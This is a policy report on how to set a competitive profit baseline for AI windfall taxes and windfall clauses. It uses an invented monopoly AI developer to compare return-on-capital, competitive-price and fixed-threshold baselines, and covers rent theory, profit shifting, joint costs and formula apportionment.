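# Choosing a Competitive Baseline to Define Excess Profits in AI Windfall Taxes and Clauses

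## What a profit baseline is and why AI proposals need one

A windfall tax is a compulsory charge on the part of a company's profit, or sometimes its revenue, above a stated level. A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits. Both leave ordinary profit alone, so someone has to choose a baseline, which is the amount of profit, rate of return or price that the rule treats as normal. Excess profit is profit above that baseline.

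The baseline can matter as much as the rate. If a company makes $10 billion in profit and faces a 50% charge on the excess, it owes $3 billion with a baseline of $4 billion, but only $500 million with a baseline of $9 billion. An ordinary corporate income tax needs no such baseline because it applies from the first dollar of taxable profit. Lawmakers still have to decide which costs a company may deduct, but not how much it ought to earn.

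### The tax and the clause

The clause is the newer idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI firm could promise that profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to its shareholders as usual, and that everything above the ceiling would go to humanity as a whole. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling. He offered it as one way to honour what he called the common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all.

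Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, turned the sketch into a proposal. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) defined the windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A year later, in a much longer report also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) used a numerical threshold instead. They measured profit before income taxes and suggested that a windfall begins at around 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries, with payments that rise by brackets. The 2019 baseline requires a judgement about what the firm would have earned without the breakthrough, whereas the 2020 baseline requires only the firm's accounts and an estimate of world output.

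The purpose was the same in both versions. If AI replaces a great deal of human work and a few firms collect the gains, the clause would pay for people who lost their livelihoods and spread the wealth beyond the shareholders. Firms might sign, the 2020 report argued, for the goodwill of customers, staff and governments, and because the expected cost is low. O’Keefe and colleagues put rough numbers on this. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, and would then owe $488 billion every year for good. Discounting at 10% a year, they arrived at an expected cost today of $649 million in 2010 dollars, a little over half as much again as the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to discount at 10%, gives nearer $1.1 billion. The promise is still cheap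 for a firm of that size.)

Governments could tax the windfall instead of relying on a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a tax has democratic legitimacy, that firms may comply with it more reliably, and that a private contract cannot override it. They argued for the clause partly because it can be in place early, since it needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority. A legislature that waits for the windfall, by contrast, will face a company with enormous resources for lobbying.

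Their other argument is that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and only the few countries that host successful AI firms could levy one. Existing corporate taxes already tend to follow this pattern. Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, gives the example of Google in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. A clause can direct money to any country. Still, this difference between national taxes and global clauses is only a tendency. Windfall Trust itself proposes a profit tax with internationally agreed rates, and recipients of clause money could pass it to national treasuries.

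The baseline depends partly on who has to agree to it. A legislature can impose one that companies dislike, but then has to defend it against their legal challenges. A firm that signs voluntarily will want a baseline far above anything it expects to earn. The 1% figure fits that description, since O'Keefe and colleagues could find no firm in history that had reached it.

### The proposals of 2026

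Clauses remained mostly a subject for researchers, but taxes on AI became a political issue in the United States in 2026. By June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, and Representative Greg Casar wanted one on tokens, the units of data that a model processes, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which would put the shares into a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). By the start of September there was also a bill to tax tokens, which would pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

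Senator Mark Kelly came closer to proposing a tax on profit. His "AI Horizon Fund" would draw on tech profits to help workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The Tax Foundation noted that an earlier outline of the fund left the mechanism open and mentioned possible taxes on the industry's profits or revenues. A company with high sales and low profits could owe far more under a revenue tax than under a profit tax.

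The fullest inventory of AI tax options is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in October. It covers local, state and federal options, grouped into taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, and general tax reforms. Ramzanali recommends no single approach. A windfall profits tax is number 23, listed with a revenue tax and a token tax among the taxes on AI companies and products.

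Most of the 34 proposals tax something that a tax office can count or look up, such as electricity, chips, tokens or receipts. A windfall profits tax needs those records and a baseline too. Economists justify the extra work by arguing that the simpler taxes do damage. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* (Tax Policy Center), Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on computing power discourages the training that makes models better, and that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A tax on a true windfall would leave the investment behind it intact.

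The case for a baseline depends on the concept of economic rent, which is any payment above what it takes to bring a resource or activity into use. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that a government can tax rents without distorting investment, as long as the tax exempts the normal return on capital. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return just sufficient to make an investment worth undertaking. If investors would have built a data center for a 10% annual return and it earns 30%, they would still have built it if a tax took some of the extra 20 percentage points.

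All of this depends on setting the baseline correctly. If those investors need a 10% return and the law sets the baseline at 6%, the charge takes part of the return they need, and they may not build the next data center. If the baseline is 28%, nearly all the gain stays with the shareholders. Korinek and Lockwood admit that true rents are hard to tell from normal returns in practice, and Gordon and Patel say much the same about windfalls.

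Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, raised a common political objection when he told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow its development and send it abroad. The claim about slower development is weak if the charge has a well-placed baseline, because such a charge exempts the return that investors required. The concern about AI moving abroad remains, because even a company that would gladly invest under the tax would rather report its profits in a country without one. Windfall Trust expects companies to shift profits out of any country that adopts such a tax alone.

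Such a tax may raise little money at present. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, and that the large profits go to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell the infrastructure or distribute the products. This makes a windfall profits tax a poor source of money for 2027, but legislators could set a baseline now, before anyone has hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

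### The example developer

This report compares baselines using the accounts of one invented company, the example developer. It is the only seller of an AI system that does skilled office work, which it sells by the task-hour, the amount of work a skilled person would do in an hour. Before its first sale, it spent $400 billion on research, training and data centers. This spending is sunk, meaning the company cannot recover it by closing down, and the company writes it off evenly over five years. Its investors require a return of 10% a year, and it has no debt. World output is $120 trillion. The figures below are for one representative year, before corporate tax.

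Customers buy more when the price is lower. If Q is the number of task-hours sold, in billions, the highest price at which the company can sell them all is

price = 10 − Q/10 dollars.

At $10 nobody buys. Each further billion task-hours requires a price ten cents lower.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For the example developer, this is $2 per task-hour for electricity, maintenance and support, regardless of how much the company sells.

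Perfect competition is the textbook market in which many sellers offer an identical product, newcomers can enter freely, and no seller is big enough to move the price. Each seller keeps producing more as long as another unit brings in more than it costs, and that pushes the price down to marginal cost, which here would be $2.

The example developer has no rivals, so it can pick the point on the demand line that suits it best. Its revenue is price times quantity, or 10Q − Q²/10. Marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling a little more, is therefore

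marginal revenue = 10 − Q/5.

Marginal revenue falls twice as fast as the price, because to sell more the company must cut the price for every customer, including those who would have paid the old one. The company gains by expanding until marginal revenue falls to the $2 marginal cost, and loses by expanding further. Setting marginal revenue, 10 − Q/5, equal to 2 gives Q = 40 billion task-hours, where the demand line gives a price of $6.

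Going from 39 to 40 billion task-hours lowers the price from $6.10 to $6.00 and raises revenue by $2.1 billion, from $237.9 billion to $240 billion, while costs rise by $2 billion. The next billion task-hours would add only $1.9 billion in revenue for the same $2 billion cost, so the company stops at 40 billion.

| The example developer's year | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40bn task-hours × $6 | $240bn |
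| Serving cost | 40bn task-hours × $2 | $80bn |
| Operating margin | $240bn − $80bn | $160bn |
| Depreciation | $400bn ÷ 5 years | $80bn |
| Accounting profit | $160bn − $80bn | $80bn |

Accounting profit is revenue minus recorded costs, including depreciation, which is the share of past investment that the company writes off each year. It comes to $80 billion.

The $400 billion spent building the system did not affect its price. If the system had cost only $100 billion to build, the company would still charge $6 and sell 40 billion task-hours, and would report a profit of $140 billion. If it had cost $1 trillion, the company would still charge $6 and would report a loss of $40 billion. A price far above serving cost is therefore weak evidence on its own that a company has earned more than it needed to.

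The table omits the cost of capital, which is the return that investors require for putting their money into this company rather than something else of similar risk. O'Keefe and colleagues used about 10% for internet software firms, and the example developer's investors require the same. On $400 billion, that is $40 billion a year. The developer has no debt and therefore no interest to deduct, so accountants record none of this as an expense. But economists count it as a cost because investors would not have put their money in without the prospect of earning it.

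Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. Economists count the cost of capital, so the year's total is $80 billion for serving, $80 billion for depreciation and $40 billion for capital. Dividing that $200 billion by 40 billion task-hours gives an average cost of $5 each. This is $3 more than the marginal cost of $2 because it includes depreciation and capital costs, which come from investments the company made before it served anybody.

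How much of the $80 billion is excess depends on the baseline. There are three families of baseline, and they produce different amounts of excess profit for the example developer from the same accounts. A return-on-capital baseline treats as normal whatever profit gives investors their required return on the money they put in. A competitive-price baseline treats as normal the profit the company would have made at a counterfactual price, which is the price it would have charged under stated conditions that did not hold, such as the presence of rivals. A fixed threshold is an amount of money, or a share of something like GWP, that the drafters set in advance and apply without examining the company's costs or competitors.

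## Deciding which gains the charge should reach

Drafters can choose between these baselines more easily once they know what kind of gain they want to charge. Companies earn more than their investors required for very different reasons, and their accounts can look the same whatever the reason.

If a producer sells five units at $10 each and each unit costs it $6, it earns $20. Economists have at least five explanations for that $20, and two questions help to tell them apart. The first is whether competition would lower the price, since customers may be paying too much. The second is whether the activity would shrink if everyone knew beforehand that a government would take the gain, since investors may then decide not to put up the money.

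| Kind of gain | Where the $20 comes from | Would competition lower the price? | Would the activity shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly profit | A sole seller holds supply down to five units | Yes | No, unless the seller paid for its position |
| Scarcity rent | A superior site has room for only five units | No | No |
| Quasi-rent | A plant, already built, still has to pay for itself | Yes | Yes, at the next investment |
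| Innovator's temporary gain | A new method cuts the cost from $10 to $6 | Yes, once rivals copy it | Yes, if the charge takes too much |
| Luck | A sudden shortage lifts the price from $6 to $10 | Only after rivals add capacity | No, unless investors were counting on it |

### Five ways to earn $20

Monopoly profit is the profit that comes from holding the price above the level competition would allow. The seller in this case could make many more units at a cost of $6 each, but sells only five, at $10 each, because that earns the most profit, $20. Rivals with the same cost would push the price towards $6. If the seller got its position for nothing, perhaps through an exclusive government licence, a tax could take $19 of the $20 and the seller would still rather sell than close.

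David Ricardo worked out the theory of scarcity rent in the early nineteenth century to explain why good farmland earns more than bad. Suppose that many producers can make a product for $10 a unit, and that customers want more than the cheaper producers can supply. The price then has to be $10, because the $10 producers would leave if it were lower and more of them would enter if it were higher. One producer has a better site, with cheap hydroelectric power, and can make each unit for $6, including the return its investors require. The site can produce only five units, so the producer takes in $50, spends $30 and keeps $20.

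This producer has no control over the price. If it asked $10.50, its customers would go elsewhere, and if it asked $9, it would sell the same five units and earn only $15. More competitors with costs of $10 would not change the price. Only a large supply of equally good sites would lower it. A tax of $19 would not reduce output either, because the producer would still earn $1 by using the site.

Alfred Marshall added the concept of quasi-rent, which is revenue above running cost on an investment already sunk. In this example, the $6 covers only electricity and staff, and the producer also built a plant that costs it $20 a year in depreciation and required return. The owner would not have built the plant for less than $10, but once it is built, the owner will run it for anything above $6. The answer to the second question therefore depends on whether someone asks it before or after construction,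 which is why the question includes the condition that everyone knew beforehand.

The example developer shows how much the date can matter. Having spent its $400 billion, it will serve customers at any price above $2, so a surprise tax could take nearly all of this year's $160 billion operating margin without interrupting the service. But depreciation and the cost of capital account for $120 billion of that margin. Only the remaining $40 billion exceeds what investors needed before they committed the money, and the excess is smaller if they also had to cover the cost of failed attempts. Competition could reduce profits more than a well-designed tax would, because rivals with the same system could push the price towards $2 and eliminate the whole $160 billion, including the part investors needed to fund the system in the first place.

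Joseph Schumpeter stressed the temporary gain of an innovator, who profits from a new product or method until others imitate it. Suppose our producer spent $15 on research that cut its cost from $10 to $6, and that rivals will copy the method after a year. Of the $20 it earns in that year, $15 repays the research, leaving $5. A 30% charge on the $20 would take $6, so a producer that expected it would not have done the research. The producer with the hydroelectric site would have the same accounts for the year, but it would have kept producing even if the charge had taken nearly all of its gain.

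A producer can gain from luck without doing anything new. If a war closes foreign mines and the price jumps from $6 to $10, everyone still selling earns more. Magalhães and De Lillo, in *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, distinguish this gain from the profit an oil company makes by finding a new deposit, which compensates it for risk and investment. Allison Christians, a tax lawyer, makes a similar distinction in *Tax Justice Focus* (2022) between a monopolist's lasting rent and a windfall, which reaches everyone in the market through a sudden disruption. In theory, a tax could take all of a pure windfall, because nobody made plans that depended on it.

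There is a little evidence for this. Magalhães and De Lillo cite a 1954 survey of companies that had paid the American excess profits tax during the Korean War. The overwhelming majority said the tax had not affected how much they spent on new plant and equipment, or how they financed it. That is reassuring about a wartime tax, but less so about a permanent one, because investors learn to expect it. *Supernormal Returns*, a Tax Foundation paper by Watson and Muresianu that argues against higher corporate taxes, points out that oil producers need the profits from boom years to make up for the busts. If a government taxes the windfalls but doesn't share the losses, it lowers the return companies can expect over the whole cycle.

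The word "windfall" is therefore misleading for AI profits. Investors fund AI development in the hope of enormous profits, and some would not have invested otherwise. If the profits arrive, their size may surprise everyone, but they will not be luck in the way that a price jump nobody had bet on would be. The argument for taking 100% of a pure windfall does not apply to them.

### Profit without market power

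A firm with lower costs than its rivals can stay profitable indefinitely if nobody can copy whatever keeps its costs low. If it produces for $6 and an entrant can only produce for $10, the entrant cannot compete away its profit. Textbooks do mention such firms, for example the producer with the superior site, but usually as an exception. In the standard account, profit attracts new firms, which lower the price until every firm breaks even in the long run. Kennedy and Waked (2026), in *Competitive Surplus*, argue that this conclusion depends on all firms having the same costs, which is rarely true.

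They think such advantages are everywhere. A firm may be closer to its customers, be in a country with more convenient laws, or hold a patent on part of its production process. Limits on entry can also enrich a whole market of small competitors. In one of their examples, many owners of beachfront houses compete for summer tenants, but zoning rules prevent anyone from building more houses. Rents rise until the number of willing tenants matches the number of houses. Every owner earns more than it cost to provide the house, though none can influence the rent.

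The low-cost firm also has to be unable to grow much. Otherwise it would undercut its rivals and become a monopolist. Kennedy and Waked assume that a firm's average cost eventually rises as it expands, and in the example above the site has no more room. AI developers may not face a similar limit. A developer with a cheaper way of running its model can serve more customers by adding chips, as long as it can get the chips and the electricity. A cost advantage in AI may therefore turn into market power more easily than a good dam site would.

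Kennedy and Waked's argument also affects how to read price margins. Economists often measure market power with the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. For the example developer it is (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.67. Someone who took $6 to be the marginal cost of the producer with the hydroelectric site would get (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4, and might conclude that it had considerable power over the price. It has none. (The calculation goes wrong because the site is full. The producer could not make a sixth unit there, and making it somewhere else would cost $10.)

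The theory is sound, but the evidence that such profits are large is weaker. Kennedy and Waked study American industries with many sellers, such as plastics manufacturing, where the eight largest firms had 12.8% of sales in 2017, and construction, where they had 3.4%. The largest firms in these industries made fairly stable profits over ten years. But a firm that earns exactly its normal return also makes a stable profit, so the figures would have to exclude the normal return to show much about rent.

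### What a high profit rate shows

Economists argued for decades about whether high profits are a sign of market power. Joe Bain, the leading figure in the study of industrial competition in the 1950s, thought they often were. He found that profit rates averaged 11.8% in industries where the eight largest firms held more than 70% of the market, and 7.5% in industries where they held less (Panhans, 2024, *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm*). Within each group, profit rates did not vary with concentration. Bain concluded that once a few firms hold enough of the market, they can usually price like monopolists. He also found that profits were higher in industries that were very hard to enter.

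Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, proposed that the cause ran the other way. A firm that finds a cheaper method or makes a better product earns more and takes customers from its rivals, so the industry becomes concentrated because that firm is good at what it does. Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023) recounts that Demsetz later traced the idea to a remark he heard at the University of Chicago, that General Motors was the only company making money from cars. If the big carmakers had been keeping prices high together, the smaller ones should have made money too, because they sold at the same high prices, whereas a cost advantage helps only the firm that has it.

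Demsetz's data fitted this explanation. Large firms in concentrated industries had lower costs than their smaller rivals, while large firms elsewhere had no such advantage. In *The Gains and Losses from Industrial Concentration* (1977), Sam Peltzman then tried to measure both effects by examining prices and costs separately. He found that concentration was associated with higher prices, but much more strongly with lower costs. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, sees this as vindicating Demsetz. Leonard Weiss, who reviewed many studies in the tradition of Bain, gave more weight to the evidence on prices and concluded that concentration made a real difference to them as well as to profits.

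Both sides can be right about the same company. It may grow because its costs are low, then raise its prices because it is large. Bain did not deny that low costs can lead to growth. Panhans notes that he praised the supermarket chains, which could undersell independent grocers by 10% to 15% and still make a profit.

In the American government's antitrust case against IBM, which began in 1969, witnesses for both sides agreed that IBM was highly profitable but disagreed about what this showed. Weiss, testifying for the government, took the profits as evidence of monopoly, while Franklin Fisher, testifying for IBM, saw them as a reward for innovation and risk, along with rents from past achievements. Fisher also objected that accounting costs differ from economic costs, and that competitive industries break even only in the long run. The government dropped the case in 1982.

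The dispute between Bain and Demsetz matters less for a windfall charge than it did for antitrust. They disagreed about whether more competition would lower prices, and neither answer settles how much of the profit investors needed. A firm that won its market through efficiency may still earn far more than was needed to make the effort worthwhile, and a monopolist may have needed most of its profit to pay for the research behind it. Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be lenient with efficient firms, but a tax designer has to ask how much it cost them to become efficient.

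### How a sale hides the gain

Rent can also disappear from the accounts when the asset that produces it is sold. Suppose the owner of the hydroelectric site sells it, and investors require a return of 10%. The site's rent of $20 a year, if it continues indefinitely, adds $200 to the price a buyer will pay. The buyer then earns $20 a year on that $200, which is just a normal return. Economists call this capitalisation, because the price of the asset now includes the value of the future rent.

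Monopoly profit works the same way. Suppose the example developer spends $80 billion a year to keep its $400 billion of capital intact, and every year looks like the last. Its owners can then take out $80 billion a year, which makes the company worth $800 billion at a required return of 10%. Before a sale, the normal return on its capital is $40 billion and the other $40 billion of profit is excess. If someone buys the company for $800 billion and the law counts the purchase price as capital, the normal return doubles to $80 billion and the excess falls to zero, even though customers still pay $6 per task-hour.

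In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock described the political consequence, which he called the transitional gains trap. A city that limits the number of taxis enriches whoever holds the licences at the start. Later drivers pay full price for a licence and earn an ordinary living. If the city then lifts the limit, those drivers lose what they paid, while the original holders have long since sold their licences and kept the gain. So the current owners fight hard to keep the limit, even though it no longer makes them rich. Kennedy and Waked describe a similar loss under rent control, which lowers the market value of the houses and imposes a one-off capital loss on whoever owns them at the time.

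A rule can prevent the excess from disappearing by counting only what companies spent on building the system, not what later buyers paid for it. The charge can then still reach the $40 billion, but the buyer who paid $800 billion for the developer has a fair complaint. Who bears the cost depends on when the charge is announced. If everyone knows before the sale that a charge will take half of the $40 billion each year, the company yields $60 billion a year and sells for $600 billion, so the founders and early investors bear the cost. The buyer bears it if the charge comes as a surprise after the sale. This is a good argument for settling a baseline before shares in AI companies change hands at prices that include the monopoly profit.

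### Is taxing rent really costless?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, take the case for taxing rent to its limit. They write that governments could tax rents at rates approaching 100% where they can identify them. Their argument needs three premises:

1. People who expect to keep the return they require will go ahead, even if they also expect to lose the rest.
2. The tax office can tell the rent from the part that people required.
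3. The tax treats losses as generously as it treats gains harshly.

By definition, losing rent changes nobody's decision. The hard part is to build a tax that takes only rent.

Korinek and Lockwood illustrate the idea with a model of an economy in which output is

Y = A K^γ F^(1−γ).

Here K is capital that people can make more of, such as data centers, F is a fixed factor that nobody can make more of, such as land, and A is productivity. The share of income that goes to the owners of K is γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.7, the owners of capital receive $70 of every $100 of output and the owners of the fixed factor receive $30.

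A tax on the $30 does not change production, because the same amount of F exists whatever its owners earn. A tax on the normal return to K leads people to save and build less, and if the capital stock falls by 10%, output falls by about 7%. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government that cannot raise consumption taxes any further should keep taxing the fixed factor for as long as doing so moves money towards people to whom an extra dollar matters more.

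Korinek and Lockwood also consider a government that cannot tell K and F apart and has to tax both at the same rate. The best rate is then higher than it would be if there were only capital to tax, because part of the revenue is raised without discouraging investment, but the tax still discourages some investment. Most governments that levy windfall taxes are probably in this position.

The model fits scarcity rent better than it fits an AI monopoly, because land exists without anyone paying to create it, while someone had to pay for the example developer's system. Korinek and Lockwood mention unique datasets, orbital slots for satellites and deposits of rare earths as possible fixed factors in an AI economy. They warn that some things look fixed only in the short run. Companies can find new deposits of rare earths, for example, if searching is profitable.

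They extend the conclusion to monopoly profit without a formal model, and they are right about pricing. A company that keeps half of its profit above some fixed amount still wants that profit to be as large as possible, so the example developer would still charge $6 and sell 40 billion task-hours. Edwin Seligman made this argument in 1892, as Kennedy and Waked recall. However, it applies to a monopoly that already exists and does not address whether anyone would have built it if they had expected the tax.

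The most serious difficulty, which Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, is risk. A very high return may compensate investors for the chance of losing everything. In principle a cash-flow tax solves this. The company deducts its whole investment at once, but cannot deduct interest. With a 50% tax, an investment of $100 saves $50 in tax, so the investors put in $50 and the government puts in the rest. If the project brings in $110, each side gets $55, and the investors have still made 10%. If it brings in nothing, each side loses $50. But this works only if the government pays its half. A new company with no profits has nothing to deduct the $100 from, and few governments would pay it the $50, so its investors bear all of the losses and receive half of the gains.

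Watson and Muresianu divide profits above the normal return by source, and argue that profits from market power respond least to tax, while those from risk and innovation do respond. They cite a study of changes in US state corporate taxes, in which companies facing higher taxes cut research, filed fewer patents and introduced fewer products. Another study, which linked patents to inventors' tax returns, implied that raising the tax on inventors' earnings from zero to 30% would reduce innovation by about 5 percentage points, and that raising it from 30% to 60% would reduce innovation by roughly another 15.

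This evidence shows that innovators care about tax, but it does not test the claim that taxing rent is harmless. The taxes applied to corporate profit and inventors' earnings in general, including what the inventors needed to make the work worthwhile. A charge that started only above a generous baseline might have had a much smaller effect, but nobody has tested one on AI companies.

Part of the disagreement is over what "normal return" means. Korinek and Lockwood include the reward for risk. Watson and Muresianu generally use "normal" for the safe rate alone, though they note that some economists include risk. Suppose safe investments pay 3%, investors want 10% for something as risky as an AI company, and the company earns 20%. Watson and Muresianu would call 17 points of this return supernormal and warn against taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood would call only 10 points rent, and would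 agree that taxing the other 7 does harm. The two sides would still disagree about whether the prospect of those 10 points helped get the company started.

Estimates of normal returns are just as unsettled for the economy as a whole. Watson and Muresianu cite a US Treasury study in which normal returns fell from 40% of corporate returns in 1992–2002 to 25% in 2003–2013. The Tax Foundation's estimate, which adds unincorporated businesses and firms with losses and subtracts interest and some taxes, puts the normal share at 74% for 1968–2007. The Treasury found the smallest normal shares in industries such as information technology, which also do the most research. A tax on measured excess would therefore raise much of its revenue from the industries where it is hardest to tell rent from the reward for innovation.

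In 2017, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz approached innovators' profits by asking how open the race to innovate is, according to *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary on a wiki devoted to taxing land and other rents. If anyone can enter, people keep joining until the expected prize just covers the expected cost, so on average there is no rent to tax, even if the winner makes a large profit. If only a few can enter, because talent is scarce or the first firm gains a lasting advantage, the winners can expect to earn more than innovation costs them. For AI, this seems a better question than whether the profits come from innovation, since they obviously do. But answering it requires estimating what everyone in the race expected at the start, including those who lost.

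Kennedy and Waked also object that a tax that rises with profit can shift production to higher-cost rivals, even when the rents it taxes do not come from innovation. A low-cost firm with other uses for its money stops expanding when the next unit would earn less than the best alternative. The tax makes it stop sooner, leaving rivals to make some of the units. This would happen only if the alternatives escaped the tax, because the same charge on every use of the firm's money would not change the comparison. The objection therefore matters more the narrower a windfall tax on AI is.

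### Matching the gains to the aim

A charge meant to raise money with as little damage as possible should fall on scarcity rent, gains from luck that played no part in anyone's decision to invest, and monopoly profit above the cost of creating the monopoly. It should exempt all other gains, including the quasi-rents that repay an investment. For the example developer, at most $40 billion a year would be subject to the charge. Whether investors would have gone ahead without a gain matters far more for this purpose than what caused it, which points towards a baseline set by return on capital.

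A charge meant to redistribute should reach a wider range of gains. A worker who has lost a job to AI is no better off because the profit went to an efficient firm rather than a monopolist. Kennedy and Waked's low-cost competitors are as suitable a source of money as the example developer, although a rule aimed at market power would miss them. Someone concerned mainly with inequality may also accept a charge on some normal returns if the alternative is to miss most of the rent. A high fixed threshold suits this aim reasonably well because only the size of the gain determines whether the charge applies. A company's profit is a less certain guide to who can afford to pay, since a pension fund for nurses can own shares in a very profitable firm. Magalhães and De Lillo report that the economist Alfred Buehler objected in 1940 that companies have no ability to pay in a personal sense.

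If the aim is to curb the power of AI companies, monopoly profit is the natural target, but a tax is a weak tool for this aim. The example developer charges $6 with or without the tax. Antitrust enforcement or price regulation could lower the price, and customers would keep the money that a tax would have sent to the government. A tax can, however, reduce the profit from becoming dominant and leave a dominant company with less to spend on lobbying or on buying its rivals. Magalhães and De Lillo describe a corporate tax that the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah has proposed for this purpose. It would exempt normal returns and take a sharply higher share, for example 80%, of income above $10 billion a year.

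Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives a reason to tax more than rent. He argues that taxes also help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, and that this may be worth far more than the investment a tax on capital discourages. If the owners of AI become enormously rich while most people lose their jobs, the public may not care which part of that fortune economists would call a normal return. On this view, a baseline that is neutral towards investment could still be too high.

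## Deciding whose profit to measure and over which activity

The example developer is one company with one product, so its profit is easy to find. Real AI companies have subsidiaries, sell other products, operate in many countries and buy most of their computing power from companies that make large profits themselves. Before comparing profit with a baseline, drafters have to decide whose profit to count, from which activities, in which countries and over what period.

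### One company or the whole group

A large company usually consists of a parent and many subsidiaries, each with its own accounts. If a charge applies to each separately, the group can split its profit to stay under a threshold. The illustrative clause of O'Keefe and colleagues charges nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the part between 1% and 10%. With GWP at $120 trillion, a company that earns $2.4 trillion owes about $251 billion. If it splits into two companies earning $1.2 trillion each, and the clause treats them as unrelated, they owe less than $22 billion together.

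The remedy is to use consolidated accounts, which add up the whole group's profits and cancel out payments between its members. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent and make the clause cover every subsidiary, wherever it earns its money, so that moving profit within the group doesn't change the amount owed. They add that a court could treat such a move as a fraudulent conveyance, a transfer that puts assets out of a creditor's reach. Nor could a company avoid the clause by first paying the windfall to shareholders as dividends, because American companies can pay dividends only from what remains after allowing for their debts. This limit on dividends protects the windfall only if the clause is legally binding.

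Consolidated accounts combine a parent company only with the companies it controls, so they don't capture looser ties. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing power and distributes its models, but the two companies publish separate accounts.

### AI profit or all profit

Amazon's operating margin, or operating profit as a share of revenue, was 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is a margin of about 39%, compared with less than 7% for the rest of Amazon. Even AWS is not purely an AI business, since it also runs ordinary websites and databases.

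Measuring profit across a whole corporate group can cancel out one company's excess. Suppose the example developer's parent also owns a chain of shops that cost $500 billion to build and earns $10 billion a year. At a required return of 10%, the shops fall $40 billion short of a normal return while the developer exceeds its own by $40 billion, so the group has no excess. If the law counts what the shops cost to build, rather than what the parent paid for them, a very profitable developer has a reason to buy a struggling business with a lot of capital. The AI developer xAI is part of SpaceX, as Ramzanali notes, so a group measure would combine xAI's results with SpaceX's earnings from rockets and satellites.

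Measuring only the AI business avoids this, but then accountants have to decide which costs belong to it.

### Costs that several products share

Training a large model is expensive, but the finished model can serve many industries at little extra cost. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described this in a 2024 paper, according to the wiki summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Training is a joint cost, meaning the company incurs it once for several products.

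Suppose the example developer adds a coding product that uses the same model. It brings in $60 billion a year and costs $40 billion to serve. The developer's total profit rises from $80 billion to $100 billion, and its normal return is still $40 billion, so its excess profit is $60 billion. If a charge applies only to the office product, someone has to split the $80 billion of depreciation and the $40 billion normal return between the two products.

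| How the company splits the joint costs | Depreciation charged to the office product | Office product's profit | Office product's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue (80% to office) | $64bn | $96bn | $64bn |
| By serving cost (two-thirds to office) | $53bn | $107bn | $80bn |
| All to office, as the original purpose | $80bn | $80bn | $40bn |

The excess in the last column doubles or halves depending on the method, and all three methods are defensible. Learning more about the company wouldn't settle which is right, because it would still spend the full $400 billion if it dropped either product and kept the other. Accountants can require a company to use the same method every year, but the method is still a convention. It is safer to measure profit over everything that uses the model.

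### One country or the world

A national tax has a similar problem because it must separate the profit earned at home from the rest. Most countries start from the separate accounts of the subsidiaries in their territory. The example developer could transfer its model to a subsidiary in a country without a windfall tax and pay that subsidiary a royalty of $2 per task-hour. The royalty on 40 billion task-hours would be $80 billion, which would eliminate the developer's profit at home.

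Tax authorities try to prevent this by requiring an arm's-length price, the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. There may be no comparable licence for a model that nobody else has. If the company's expert defends a royalty of $2 and the government's expert argues for 50 cents, they disagree about $60 billion of profit.

Formula apportionment starts from the group's worldwide profit and divides it between countries according to factors such as sales, payroll and physical assets. American states divide corporate income this way. The royalty then has no effect, since it never leaves the group. But each country's share depends on the formula. Suppose the developer's home country has 50% of its sales and 90% of its payroll. Dividing by sales gives the home country $40 billion of the profit, and dividing by payroll gives it $72 billion. If the home country uses payroll while all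 the others use sales, together they claim 140% of the profit. If the home country uses sales while the others use payroll, they claim only 60%.

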